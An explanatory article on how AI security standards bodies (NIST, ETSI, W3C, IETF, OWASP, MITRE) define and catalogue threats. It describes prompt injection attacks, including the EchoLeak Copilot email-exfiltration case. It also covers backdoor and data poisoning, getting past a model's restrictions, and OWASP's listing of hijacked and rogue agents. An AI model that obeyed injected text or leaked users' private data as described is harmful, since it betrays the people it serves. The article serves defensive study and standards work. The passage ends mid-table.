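# How technical standards bodies define AI security threats

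## What standards bodies publish and how a threat enters a standard

A technical standard is a document that sets down an agreed way to build, test or describe something. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 2, which describes a standard as "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", for common and repeated use. Following a standard is mostly voluntary, though a law or regulation may refer to one. In AI security, standards contain definitions, lists of attacks, minimum requirements and protocol rules. Engineers can use them to learn what might go wrong with a system that learns from data or acts on someone's behalf.

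Read strictly, the Guide 2 definition excludes much of the written advice on AI security. The best-known documents include government guidance, lists that volunteers maintain, and unapproved drafts. It still makes sense to treat all their publishers as standards bodies, because they borrow one another's definitions.

### The basic words

The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, defines a threat as something that may happen and would have an adverse effect if it did. A vulnerability is the weakness that makes the threat possible. It can be in a design, an implementation, a procedure or an assumption that turns out to be false. A harm is the adverse effect itself.

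If an AI assistant reads a user's email, one threat is that a stranger might send a message containing instructions and the assistant might obey them. The vulnerability is that the assistant can't reliably tell its owner's instructions from other text it reads. The harm would be the stranger getting the user's private emails. A threat model brings these together in one document that describes the system, what can go wrong, who would suffer and what the designers do about it.

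NIST's online glossary lists more than twenty definitions of *threat* from different publications. Most describe an event that could harm an organisation, individuals or the nation through unauthorised access, the destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. They are narrower than the W3C definition in one respect, because the W3C doesn't list the ways the harm could happen. A few of the NIST definitions barely agree with the rest. One defines a threat as "the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event occurring", which is a quantity rather than an event. NIST's definition of *vulnerability*, a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger, is less of a problem.

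Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of defences against those attacks. Data poisoning means tampering with training data to make the model behave as the attacker wants. Evasion means altering the input to a model that has already been trained. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning, mentions altered images that led vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in material the model reads, such as a web page or the email above. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as a browser or a payment account, to pursue a goal someone has set for it. Prompt injection matters more for agents than for chatbots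 because an agent can carry out the instructions.

### The bodies and their rules

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols that computers use to exchange data over the internet. It has no members, and anyone can take part. Its working groups decide by "rough consensus" rather than by voting. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes rough consensus as a state in which the group has addressed every objection without necessarily accommodating it. The group's chair judges whether the group has reached that state. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the IETF's committee of senior managers, then approves the text.

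The W3C has members, mostly organisations. Under W3C's *Process Document* (2023), any entity may join, and groups can also bring in invited experts. Consensus means that a substantial number of people support a decision and nobody sustains an objection. If a group cannot reach consensus, the chair may record a decision with dissent. As a last resort, the group can vote, with one ballot per organisation. A new edition took effect in August 2025, but the main changes that W3C (2025) announced do not alter this definition of consensus. The OpenID Foundation, a smaller non-profit, maintains protocols for logging in and proving identity. Anyone who signs its contributor agreement can work on a specification, and the foundation's members vote on the final text.

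Countries have more influence in the formal international bodies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee for AI. National standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, send the experts and cast the votes. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating countries that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and they give larger countries more votes.

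Europe has a third recognised body, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which companies, public authorities and research organisations join directly. Its committee for securing AI, *TC SAI*, writes ETSI's AI security texts and responds to policy requests from the EU. When the European Commission requests a standard to support a law and formally lists it, a company that follows the standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Using the standard is voluntary, but companies that don't use it must prove compliance another way.

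NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce and has no members to vote on its documents. NIST staff write a draft, often with outsiders, then publish it for comment and revise it, and NIST's own Editorial Review Board approves the final version. People from NIST and its AI Safety Institute, Northeastern University, Cisco and the UK AI Security Institute wrote the attack catalogue. For its 2024 plan, NIST received more than 65 comments before drafting and another 57 on the draft. NIST calls its practice guides "consensus-created" in the catalogue, but the consensus is looser than the IETF's or the W3C's because NIST weighs the comments itself. Following the guidance is voluntary.

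The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community open to anyone, has an even less formal process. Each project's leaders decide what goes into its lists of security risks. Staff at MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintain public catalogues of attacks and software weaknesses and accept outside contributions. OWASP and MITRE publications have only as much authority as their users give them.

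### The ladder of documents

A reader who finds a definition of "prompt injection" in an official-looking document needs to know how many people have agreed to it. The format is a poor guide because an individual's draft and a finished internet standard look much the same.

| Document | Who approves it | Consensus behind it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Internet-Draft | Nobody | None | No formal status; expires after six months without an update |
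| IETF RFC | The IESG | Rough consensus of the IETF | Anything from background information to Internet Standard |
| W3C Group Note | The group that publishes it | That group's decision only | Reference document, without W3C endorsement |
| W3C Recommendation | Working group, W3C staff and member review | Consensus of the W3C as a whole | W3C recommends wide use |
| ETSI Technical Specification | ETSI technical committee | Consensus of the committee | Voluntary specification |
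| European Standard (EN) | National standards bodies, by ballot | Agreement across countries | Voluntary; national bodies adopt it as their own |
| NIST draft | NIST releases it for comment | None yet | Open to revision |
| NIST final publication | NIST's Editorial Review Board | Public comment, no outside vote | Voluntary guidance |

The label "RFC" (Request for Comments) does not show how much agreement a document has, because the IETF is only one of several sources of RFCs. Halpern and Rescorla (2020), in *IETF Stream Documents Require IETF Rough Consensus*, closed a gap in the IETF's own rules, which had allowed some RFCs to be published without agreement. They point out that the Independent Stream remains available for texts the community cannot agree on, and that the stream for research documents explicitly publishes minority opinions. An RFC on AI agents might therefore have the agreement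 of the whole IETF or only of a few authors, and readers have to check the header to find out which. An RFC with IETF consensus is still not necessarily a standard. Resnick's essay has that consensus, but its status is "Informational".

The W3C's document labels can mislead in a similar way. A Working Draft may be on its way to becoming a Recommendation without representing the consensus of the group that wrote it. A Note need not advance any further, although the W3C can make it a "Statement" after wide review and a decision by its members. The Threat Modeling Guide is a Group Note Draft, one step below a Note. The W3C's Security Interest Group endorses it, but the W3C itself does not.

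NIST's drafts and final publications are easier to tell apart. NIST (2023) published an initial public draft of an earlier edition of its attack catalogue, and the March 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, is a final publication. NIST still made changes after the final edition came out, replacing the file with a corrected one in April 2025 and flagging a further error in June.

### From a concern to a text

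An engineer worried about web pages that carry hidden instructions for AI agents can describe the threat in an IETF draft. IETF's *Internet-Drafts* explains that anyone can author a draft and that the opinions in it are the author's alone. At the W3C, people make proposals in open Community Groups, or a member submits one. NIST asks the public for information before it writes. Governments have more influence. For example, Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, an account from the UK's technology ministry, describes how guidelines from British and American cyber agencies fed into a UK code of practice, which ETSI built on in a technical specification and then in the European Standard EN 304 223.

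Next, a group has to accept that the concern is within its scope. IETF chairs issue a call for adoption. If the working group agrees, the draft normally gets a new name beginning with "draft-ietf-", according to the IETF's guide to document states. Checking for that prefix is the quickest way to tell a group's work from one person's opinion. W3C groups work under charters that the members have reviewed, and a group can answer a reviewer by pointing to its charter. A concern can therefore drop out at this stage even if nobody judged it unimportant. For example, NIST's catalogue leaves out failures that involve no attacker, such as plain inaccuracy, because the research literature it organises does not cover them.

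The concern then needs a name and a definition. NIST's 2024 plan listed terminology and taxonomy among the topics that were urgent and ready for standards. In the catalogue, Vassilev and colleagues classify instructions hidden in a web page as "indirect prompt injection" and give the attack the identifier NISTAML.015. The identifier appears under three headings because the attack can make a system unavailable, corrupt its output or expose private data. A fixed label allows a test report and a purchasing contract to refer to the same attack.

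Defining a threat doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. The group has to tie the definition to a requirement or a warning. Requirements typically use the words "must" or "should", which have fixed meanings in IETF and W3C texts. Warnings usually go into a section called "Security Considerations". Halpern and Rescorla included one even in a document that deals only with publishing procedure. They argued there that their rule might improve security slightly, because it blocks documents whose security aspects lack rough consensus. A group can also record a threat and accept it, or leave it to whoever builds or runs the product.

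Reviewers then raise objections. In Resnick's example, a participant calls protocol X a hack and prefers the cleaner protocol Y. The others reply that they already have a lot of code similar to X, and that an untested Y might not work across different systems. If the group has truly weighed the objection, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector is still unhappy. By the same reasoning, a hundred people in favour and five against might not be rough consensus if the five have found a technical flaw that nobody has answered. Resnick admits that, in practice, groups often slip back towards majority rule.

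The W3C procedure is more formal. Anyone, including non-members, can file a Formal Objection, and a specification cannot advance until the objection is resolved. Under the 2023 rules, the staff have up to 90 days to find a settlement before they must start forming a council from the W3C's two standing boards. The W3C also tells groups to prefer the proposal that provokes the weakest objections, even over one that a large majority supports but a few people strongly oppose. For a contested threat, this probably favours a mild warning over a strict requirement, since a warning places little burden on anyone.

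A specification then needs approval. Under *Process 2025* (Daoust, 2025), a W3C specification becomes a Recommendation after a working group decision, staff approval and a review by the members. The W3C also normally wants evidence that people have implemented it. The IETF requires less at first. A Proposed Standard usually needs no working implementation, while a full Internet Standard needs several independent ones and real operating experience. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), which sets out these rules, is a restatement of the IETF's procedures and was still an Internet-Draft in June 2026. Working code is good evidence that a protocol functions, but much weaker evidence that its designers considered the right threats.

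Finally, others cite the text, and a definition can spread far beyond the people who debated it. The W3C guide aligns its terms with NIST's guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30. According to the NIST glossary, the definition of "threat" in SP 800-30 came from CNSSI 4009, a glossary for US national security systems, and the 2015 edition of CNSSI 4009 cites SP 800-30 as the source of its definition. More than a dozen other publications took the definition from SP 800-30, either directly or through one other document, some with small changes.

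Standards writers disagree about what these documents should contain. Some think they should first name and list attacks and weaknesses. Others want baseline security requirements for every AI system in scope. Others think a threat model must cover harms to people, including those who never use the system, and still others want protection built into the protocols themselves as safe defaults. A newer kind of document covers the AI system itself as a source of the threat. ETSI's committee already works on cases where AI is "the 'problem'", as well as on defending AI systems.

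## The view that attacks and weaknesses must first be named and listed

People who hold this view think AI security needs a shared vocabulary before it needs requirements. If one company uses "data poisoning" for any bad training data and another uses it only for deliberate tampering, a standard that requires both to prevent data poisoning will mean something different to each, and a tester can't fairly check either of them against it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that different communities use notably different terms for attacks on machine learning. They want their catalogue to "inform other standards and future practice guides" by "establishing a common language". In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a slide deck, Vassilev (2025) calls the catalogue "a foundational standard", although NIST publishes it only as voluntary guidance.

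Press coverage of the catalogue offers some evidence that people don't yet share the terms. Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) introduced it as a guide to combating "artificial intelligence-powered cyberattacks", which are attacks that use AI, but the catalogue covers attacks on AI. SecurityWeek swapped predictive and generative AI when explaining the difference between them. These errors are small, but both outlets write for specialists, and the catalogue depends on both distinctions.

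### How NIST classifies an attack

The catalogue is a taxonomy that sorts attacks into classes and subclasses. To place an attack, a reader has to identify the type of system it targets, the stage of the system's life when it happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge.

The classification starts with the type of system, predictive or generative. Predictive AI, such as a spam filter or a face recognition system, assigns a label or a number to its input. Generative AI produces text, images or other content. Many attacks on predictive systems also work on generative ones, but generative systems have extra weak points because users give them instructions in ordinary language and applications feed them outside documents. Different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build products on it, so a weakness in a widely used model can end up in many products.

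An attack takes place at either the training stage or the deployment stage. During training, an attacker tampers with the data the model learns from or with the model itself. At deployment, the model is already trained, and the attacker works through its inputs. Generative models are usually trained first on huge amounts of data, often collected from the internet, and then fine-tuned on smaller datasets. Both phases are vulnerable to poisoning.

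Vassilev and colleagues take three of the attacker's possible goals from ordinary computer security:

- An availability breakdown stops other people from using the system properly.
- An integrity violation makes the system produce what the attacker wants instead of what it should.
- A privacy compromise reveals restricted information, which can be personal data or the design of the model itself.

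For generative AI, the catalogue adds "misuse enablement", where the attacker wants to get past restrictions set by the system's owner, such as a refusal to produce harmful material. The catalogue doesn't specify which uses count as harmful. It argues that the techniques for getting past restrictions are much the same whatever the restrictions are for.

Capabilities are what the attacker can access or control in the system. Against a predictive system, the attacker might control some of the training data, the model's parameters (the numbers it has learned), the source code or the inputs after deployment. Some attackers can only send queries and see the answers. The list also includes a restriction, "label limit", for cases where the attacker can supply training examples but someone else labels them. For generative AI, the list includes "resource control", the ability to change a document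 or web page that the model will read.

The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box" (full knowledge of the system) to "black-box" (little or none), with "gray-box" covering everything in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it to test a defence against the worst case.

Vassilev and colleagues mostly leave attacks on the servers and software around a model to older cybersecurity taxonomies. This makes their catalogue more manageable, but someone securing a product will need at least one other list.

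### Two attacks classified

One of the oldest examples in the catalogue is an attack on spam filters that Nelson and colleagues designed in 2008. They created spam emails with long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter that learned from these emails started to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, so it blocked more genuine messages.

A spam filter sorts emails into two groups, so it is predictive AI. The attack happens during training and requires control over some of the training data. Its goal is an availability breakdown, because it makes the filter worse for everyone until the filter is hardly worth using. Nelson and colleagues assumed the attacker had white-box knowledge, including knowledge of the training algorithm and the data. The attack is therefore classified as data poisoning, with the identifier NISTAML.013.

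Changing one of those answers can change the class. If the attacker wants the filter to misjudge only a few chosen messages, the goal is an integrity violation and the attack is targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024). If the attacker trains the filter to let through any email containing a secret phrase, the attack is backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023). That attacker must also control later inputs, because the phrase has to appear in them.

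The distinction helps defenders. Availability poisoning usually lowers the filter's overall accuracy. Targeted poisoning changes only a few results, so the same measurement could easily miss it. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". A requirement to "monitor for data poisoning" might therefore help catch the first attack but do almost nothing about the second. This is probably the best practical argument for settling the names first.

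The email assistant from the previous section, which follows instructions in a stranger's message and gives away private emails, is a good example of indirect prompt injection. The assistant runs on a language model, so the attack is classified under generative AI, and it happens after deployment. The attacker's goal is a privacy compromise. The attacker needs resource control, which here only means being able to email the user. A black-box attacker could do this without access to the assistant.

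The identifier is NISTAML.015, under the privacy heading. But NISTAML.039, "compromising connected resources", also fits, so two careful testers could file the same incident under different numbers. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate NISTAML.039 with almost the same example.

Direct prompt injection (NISTAML.018) differs from the indirect form mainly in who the attacker is. In a direct attack the user types the malicious instructions, while in an indirect attack a third party plants them and the user is often the victim. Both work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a program treats a user's text as a database command.

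The numbering has other inconsistencies. Indirect prompt injection has one identifier whatever the attacker's goal, but model poisoning has three, one each for availability, integrity and the supply chain. Two identifiers in the main text, NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017, are missing from the index. The error that Vassilev and colleagues flagged in June 2025 is on the page where those two would belong, so it may be this omission. These problems matter little to a human reader, but they would matter to the compliance-checking software that Vassilev hopes companies will build on the index.

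### From the first edition to the 2026 draft

*A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) was an earlier attempt at a shared vocabulary. One author worked at NIST and the other four at MITRE. The paper was still a draft in March 2023, when NIST replaced it with the first draft of the present series.

The first finished edition came out in January 2024, although its official number ends in 2023. In it, Vassilev and colleagues already separated predictive from generative AI and used the same five dimensions. It had no index and no section on agents, but it had a section on "deserialization", a flaw in which just opening a model file can run hidden code.

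The March 2025 edition dropped that section. It limited the supply-chain category to attacks that exploit how models learn from data, which moved dangerous file formats back into ordinary software security. It also widened "direct prompt injection" to "direct prompting attacks" and made misuse enablement a separate attacker goal. NIST highlighted the restructured material on generative AI and the new index of attacks and mitigations. The index has 23 attack identifiers, several listed under more than one heading. Vassilev argues that precise references make the catalogue easier to adopt and teach from.

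New sections on real attacks were a useful check on a taxonomy based mainly on research papers. In one case, researchers studied 4,600 web page samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 in which attackers had altered the images to fool the detector. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than using the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature.

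In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues gave agents two paragraphs. They noted that an agent is vulnerable to the same attacks as the model inside it, but with worse consequences, because an attacker who hijacks the agent can run code or steal data from the environment it runs in. They described security research on agents as in its early stages.

The latest edition is a draft, renumbered SP 2400-102. Vassilev and colleagues released it on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic "SI" systems (short for "super intelligence", NIST's new term for AI) and how to mitigate them. It has two indexes, one for attacks in general and a new one for attacks on agents.

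The second index is the most important change because it allows attacks on agents to have their own labels. Under the 2025 scheme, a hidden instruction that makes a chatbot give a bad summary and one that makes an agent run an attacker's code could both be labeled NISTAML.015, although a security team would treat them very differently. The draft may still change after the comment period, so it is too early to build anything permanent on its identifiers.

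The slow pace of updates is a weakness. Vassilev's slides describe the catalogue as "maintained annually", but 14 months passed between the first two editions and another 20 before the new draft appeared. Companies were deploying agents throughout that time with only two paragraphs of NIST taxonomy to guide them.

### What the catalogue admits about defences

Vassilev and colleagues take care not to imply that every attack they list has a known defence. Modern cryptography often relies on proofs that an attack can't succeed under stated conditions. According to the paper, no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms, so people mostly adopt defences because they seem to work, and a new attack can defeat them.

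Many defences against evasion have failed. One group of researchers bypassed 10 methods for detecting altered inputs, and another got around 13 published defences. Vassilev and colleagues think three approaches have held up. Adversarial training adds altered examples, correctly labelled, to the training data, but the model usually becomes less accurate on normal inputs. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the model's most common answer, which gives a provable guarantee, for some inputs, that limited changes won't alter the answer. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that no small change to an input can alter the result, but it takes a lot of computation and doesn't yet scale to large models.

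To guard against data poisoning, a dataset's publisher can release cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of the files that let anyone downloading the data detect later changes. This counters attackers who buy expired web addresses on a dataset's list and replace the content. Hashes don't help if the data was already poisoned when the publisher made them. Filtering out poisoned data is hard because an attacker may need to poison as little as about 0.001% of the data, according to Vassilev's slides.

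Privacy has a more rigorous defence called differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from a system's output. The limit is set by a number called epsilon, and a smaller epsilon means stronger protection. Strong settings reduce accuracy, so organisations often choose weak ones. The 2020 US Census release, for example, used an epsilon of 19.61. The method also protects only the training data and offers no guarantee against someone copying the model.

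Prompt injection has many partial defences. Developers can train a model to rank some instructions above others, mark untrusted text, or use a second model to detect attacks, though the second model may have the same weaknesses as the first. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that none of these offers full protection, and that designers may have to assume an attack will sometimes succeed. For example, an application could use several models with different permissions, so that the one reading strangers' emails can't send anything. NIST reached a similar conclusion in its own later work, announcing a mathematical proof that it says supports continuous monitoring and updating (NIST, 2026).

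This advice somewhat weakens the case for naming attacks first. If no defence against a named attack is reliable, a later standard can't simply list a fix for each attack. Naming attacks still helps designers know which ones to assume will happen.

### ETSI's threat ontology

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), a technical specification finished in the same month as NIST's second edition, starts from the same need for shared terms but organises them differently. ETSI argues that a taxonomy has too few kinds of relationship. In a taxonomy, forgery "is a" manipulation and manipulation "is a" threat. An ontology also records other relationships, including who acts on what and which step has to happen before another.

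In ETSI's model, a threat is the potential cause of an incident that may harm a system or organisation. It consists of an asset, a threat agent, and a harmful action by the agent against the asset. A vulnerability is a weakness together with one or more threats that can exploit it, so a weakness that nobody could exploit would not qualify. Each statement can be written as a short subject-verb-object sentence that software can process.

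In the spam example, the spammer is the threat agent, the training data is the asset, and modifying the data is the harmful action. ETSI classifies data poisoning as "information corruption", a form of manipulation, and incomplete data as a form of information loss. Incomplete data can result from carelessness as easily as from an attack, so ETSI's scheme covers problems that NIST's catalogue leaves out.

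ETSI's ontology describes attacks with several steps better than NIST's taxonomy does. For example, an attacker may need to intercept data before impersonating someone, and impersonate that person before corrupting a file. A single NIST identifier doesn't show that sequence. The ontology also covers AI as both a threat agent and a target, whereas NIST's taxonomy is about AI as a target.

The NIST catalogue is far more useful than ETSI's text for testing a particular model, because it separates several kinds of poisoning by goal and capability and describes techniques and defences for each. Much of ETSI's 28-page text explains how to build an ontology. The text has also dated quickly. ETSI restricts it to software that performs "specific, pre-defined" reasoning tasks, because it considers anything close to independent sentience to be probably decades away. Agents that choose their own steps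 already fit that restriction badly, though sentience may well be decades away.

### Lists of risks, weaknesses and flaws

Security engineers also use several lists that are closer to their daily work. The lists differ mainly in how specific their entries are. The table shows where prompt injection appears in each.

| List | What one entry describes | Who decides on entries | Entry for prompt injection |
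|---|---|---|---|
| NIST index, March 2025 | A class of attack | NIST and its co-authors | NISTAML.015 (indirect) and NISTAML.018 (direct) |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2025 | A common risk | Project leaders, with volunteers | LLM01 |
| MITRE ATLAS | An attacker's technique | MITRE staff, with outside contributors | AML.T0051 |
| CWE | A type of weakness | MITRE staff, with outside contributors | CWE-1427 |
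| CVE | One flaw in a particular product | An authorised numbering body, often the vendor | A new number for each flaw |

OWASP publishes a list of ten security risks for applications built on large language models (LLMs). Volunteers suggest and discuss candidates, then the project's leaders choose the final ten. The 2025 edition includes prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, supply chain weaknesses, data and model poisoning, and improper handling of a model's output. The other five are excessive agency, leaks of hidden instructions, weaknesses in the databases that supply a model with text, misinformation, and uncontrolled use of computing resources.

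Some listed threats aren't attacks. Excessive agency means a developer has given a system more permissions or freedom than it needs. A model can also produce misinformation without an attacker. NIST excludes ordinary inaccuracy, so even two bodies that favour listing threats disagree about what to list.

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for agents in December 2025, eleven months before NIST's draft. It covers hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and permissions, supply chains, and unexpected code execution. It also covers poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, failures that spread between agents, people's misplaced trust in agents, and rogue agents. According to Vassilev's slides, NIST was already working with OWASP on agent threats in 2025, so the two efforts aren't really competing.

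MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) catalogues what attackers do. It groups techniques under tactics, the attacker's immediate aims at each stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data. ATLAS includes techniques based on real incidents or demonstrations by researchers, and its case studies show how the techniques fit together in an attack. In one case that the NIST catalogue also cites, researchers got past Proofpoint's email protection by training their own copy of its model and practising on the copy. Defenders can use such cases to work out where an attack might have been stopped.

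The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistakes in software and hardware, regardless of product. Anyone can propose a weakness, and MITRE staff work with contributors to define it before publishing it in a new version of the list. CWE-1427, published in November 2024, covers software that builds a prompt from outside input without properly separating that input from the developer's instructions. An earlier entry, CWE-1426, covers software that doesn't properly check what a generative model produces. Both entries describe mistakes in the software around the model.

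The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives numbers to individual flaws. MITRE runs it with US government funding, but hundreds of authorised organisations assign the numbers, and large vendors usually number flaws in their own products. NIST's National Vulnerability Database then adds information such as severity scores. In August 2026, NIST asked for ideas on modernising the database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities, and proposed four structural changes to rebuild the CVE system.

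### From a report to a number

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how the process works for prompt injection. Copilot is an assistant that can read a user's work emails and documents. In January 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, privately told Microsoft that a specially written email could make Copilot leak information without the user clicking on anything. When the user later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with other material and follow the email's hidden instructions.

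Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. It then assigned the flaw the number CVE-2025-32711, described it as "AI command injection" and gave it a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft and Aim Labs made the flaw public in June 2025, after the fix. Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers and that customers didn't need to do anything.

The delay of about five months kept the details private until users were safe. Customers had little practical use for the number because they had no update to install, but it gave security teams, journalists and researchers a fixed name for the flaw. It also created a public record of a flaw that Microsoft could otherwise have fixed without telling anyone. Microsoft had only begun numbering such cloud flaws in 2024.

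Listing an attack makes it easier to look for, but does not ensure that anyone checks for it. The March 2025 edition of the NIST catalogue covered the general attack used in EchoLeak before EchoLeak became public. It includes attacks that make a model send private data to an address the attacker controls, and it mentions displaying images as one way to do this, based on research that was older still. Anyone at Microsoft could have known about this class of attack, but the flaw still got into the product.

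### Whether the numbering fits learned behaviour

EchoLeak was a convenient case because one company controlled the product and could close the route the data took. It's harder to see how an identifying number would work for a flaw in what a model has learned. If a model produces dangerous instructions when someone phrases a request as a story, no line of code is wrong, and there may be no corrected version to install. The developer can retrain the model, but that might only make the behaviour rarer.

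The flaw can also be difficult to reproduce. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, depending partly on settings that control randomness, and a developer can change an online model without renaming it. Vassilev and colleagues warn that tests measure a model's weaknesses at one moment and may miss what an attacker with more time or luck would find. Some attacks transfer from one model to another, and an attacker can vary a prompt by encoding it or translating it into a less common language. It is unclear whether ten variants that work on five models should be counted as one flaw or fifty.

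Inspecting the model directly doesn't solve this. Vassilev's slides show a few rows of model weights, the numbers a model learns, and call them "meaningless to scan" because the weights alone don't show how the model will behave. A later slide advises people to scan downloaded models before use. The two statements are compatible if the scanner is looking for dangerous code in the file, which ordinary security tools can find. The two CVEs cited on the slides fit this reading. One concerns the TensorFlow machine learning software and the other the Python file format pickle, and both are examples of code that runs when someone opens a model, not of anything a model has learned. The pickle CVE is disputed because some people regard the behaviour as a feature that is safe with trusted files.

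Defenders of numbering reasonably reply that customers use whole products, each with an owner who can change its configuration and permissions. If an assistant can leak emails, the product has a flaw, even when the underlying cause is the way all language models read text. This view matches the advice to design for a model that will sometimes obey an attacker. If Vassilev and colleagues are right about defences, Microsoft's fix can't have made Copilot immune to injected text in general, but it did stop the particular leak that the CVE number records.

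The reply works for flaws like EchoLeak. It doesn't work nearly as well for a model that anyone can download, where no single owner can repair every copy, or for a chatbot whose harmful answer is itself the problem. The broader labels from NIST, ATLAS and CWE fit those cases better because they don't depend on a version or an exact prompt, but a customer can't use them to find out whether a particular product is still vulnerable. A useful report on learned behaviour would probably need the date, the settings and the share of attempts that succeeded, which reports on traditional software flaws usually don't need.

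A report of a flaw in a model's learned behaviour would also need someone to receive it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people about attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST identified several tasks for future work, including improving how information about incidents is shared and clarifying who is responsible for what among model developers, the companies that deploy the models, and users. Someone who finds such a flaw may therefore have to report it to several companies, each of which can plausibly say that another should deal with it.

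### Turning lists into decisions

Some people who write the lists also criticise them. John Sotiropoulos, a co-lead of OWASP's generative AI security project, has warned that large, frequently updated guidance imposes a "cognitive tax" on security teams. OWASP responded in June 2026 with a maturity framework for agents, which Poireault (2026) describes in *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* as a decision tool. Organisations use it to identify what kind of agent they have and whether they can supervise it.

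The framework has six levels of adoption. The lowest is "shadow AI", which employees use without approval. The next three are assistants that a vendor fully controls, AI platforms connected to the organisation's data, and agents that staff assemble without writing code. The top two are agents that write and run code, and agents that the organisation has built itself. Governance has four levels, from no recognition that agents pose special risks to continuous monitoring with a way to stop an agent at once.

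An organisation places each of its agents on a grid formed by the two scales. Green cells mean supervision matches the agent, yellow cells mean security staff may not see everything it does, and red cells mean supervision is inadequate. A company might let an agent run code on its cloud systems but have only a general AI policy and occasional security tests. It can either invest in controls designed for agents, such as live monitoring and short-lived login credentials, or reduce the agent's permissions until the existing controls are enough.

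## The view that AI needs baseline security requirements

People who favour baseline requirements want a minimum that someone outside an organisation can check. OWASP's grid helps an organisation judge its own agents but doesn't give customers requirements they can hold a supplier to. A hospital buying a chatbot can learn from a list of attacks what might go wrong, but not what the supplier should have done about it or what proof to ask for. Hall argues for "clear, testable requirements" that buyers can cite in contracts and that make it easier to produce evidence for an audit.

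People who hold this view also tend to see AI security as part of ordinary cybersecurity. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, recommended in 2023 that organisations treat AI security as an addition to their existing practices. On this view, a company that already controls access to its systems, keeps backups and installs updates has many of the protections its AI needs. It needs extra rules mainly for what ordinary software doesn't have, such as training data, models and prompts.

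### What the European Standard covers

The most complete statement of this view is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223), a 16-page European Standard that ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025. It applies to AI models and systems in general, including generative AI, and calls AI security "a subset of cybersecurity".

The standard isn't meant for academics who build and test systems purely for research and will never deploy them. The exemption mentions only academics, so it's unclear whether a company's research laboratory can rely on it. An undeployed model may still have been trained on confidential records worth stealing, so the exemption probably has more to do with sparing universities the work than with an absence of threats.

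Misuse is also mostly outside the scope. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the companion to the requirements, excludes the use of AI to spread misinformation or carry out cyberattacks, although it notes that some of the same controls would help. NIST's catalogue, by contrast, counts getting past a model's restrictions as one of the attacker's goals. The distinction is unclear in practice, because the ETSI guide also tells providers of language models to test whether those restrictions can be bypassed.

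The standard assigns duties by role, and one organisation can have several roles. For the email assistant, the company that trained the language model and the company that adapted it into an assistant are both Developers. An employer that installs the assistant is a System Operator, and whoever controls access to the mailboxes is a Data Custodian. The employee who uses it is an End-user, whose only duty in the document is to protect sensitive data.

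The fifth role is the Affected Entity. ETSI defines it as people and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems", which presumably means they are affected indirectly. Someone whose private message is in the employee's inbox might qualify. Only one provision mentions Affected Entities, and it recommends helping them during and after a security incident.

The 13 principles cover five phases of a system's life cycle. Each principle contains numbered provisions, and the table counts provisions with at least one "shall" separately from those with only "should".

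| Phase | Principle | "Shall" | Only "should" | Main duty holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | 4 | 1 | Developers, operators, custodians |
| Design | 2. Design for security | 8 | 1 | Developers, operators |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 | Developers, operators |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 | Developers, operators |
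| Development | 5. Identify and protect assets | 6 | 1 | Developers, operators, custodians |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 | Developers, operators |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 | Developers, operators, custodians |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 | Developers |
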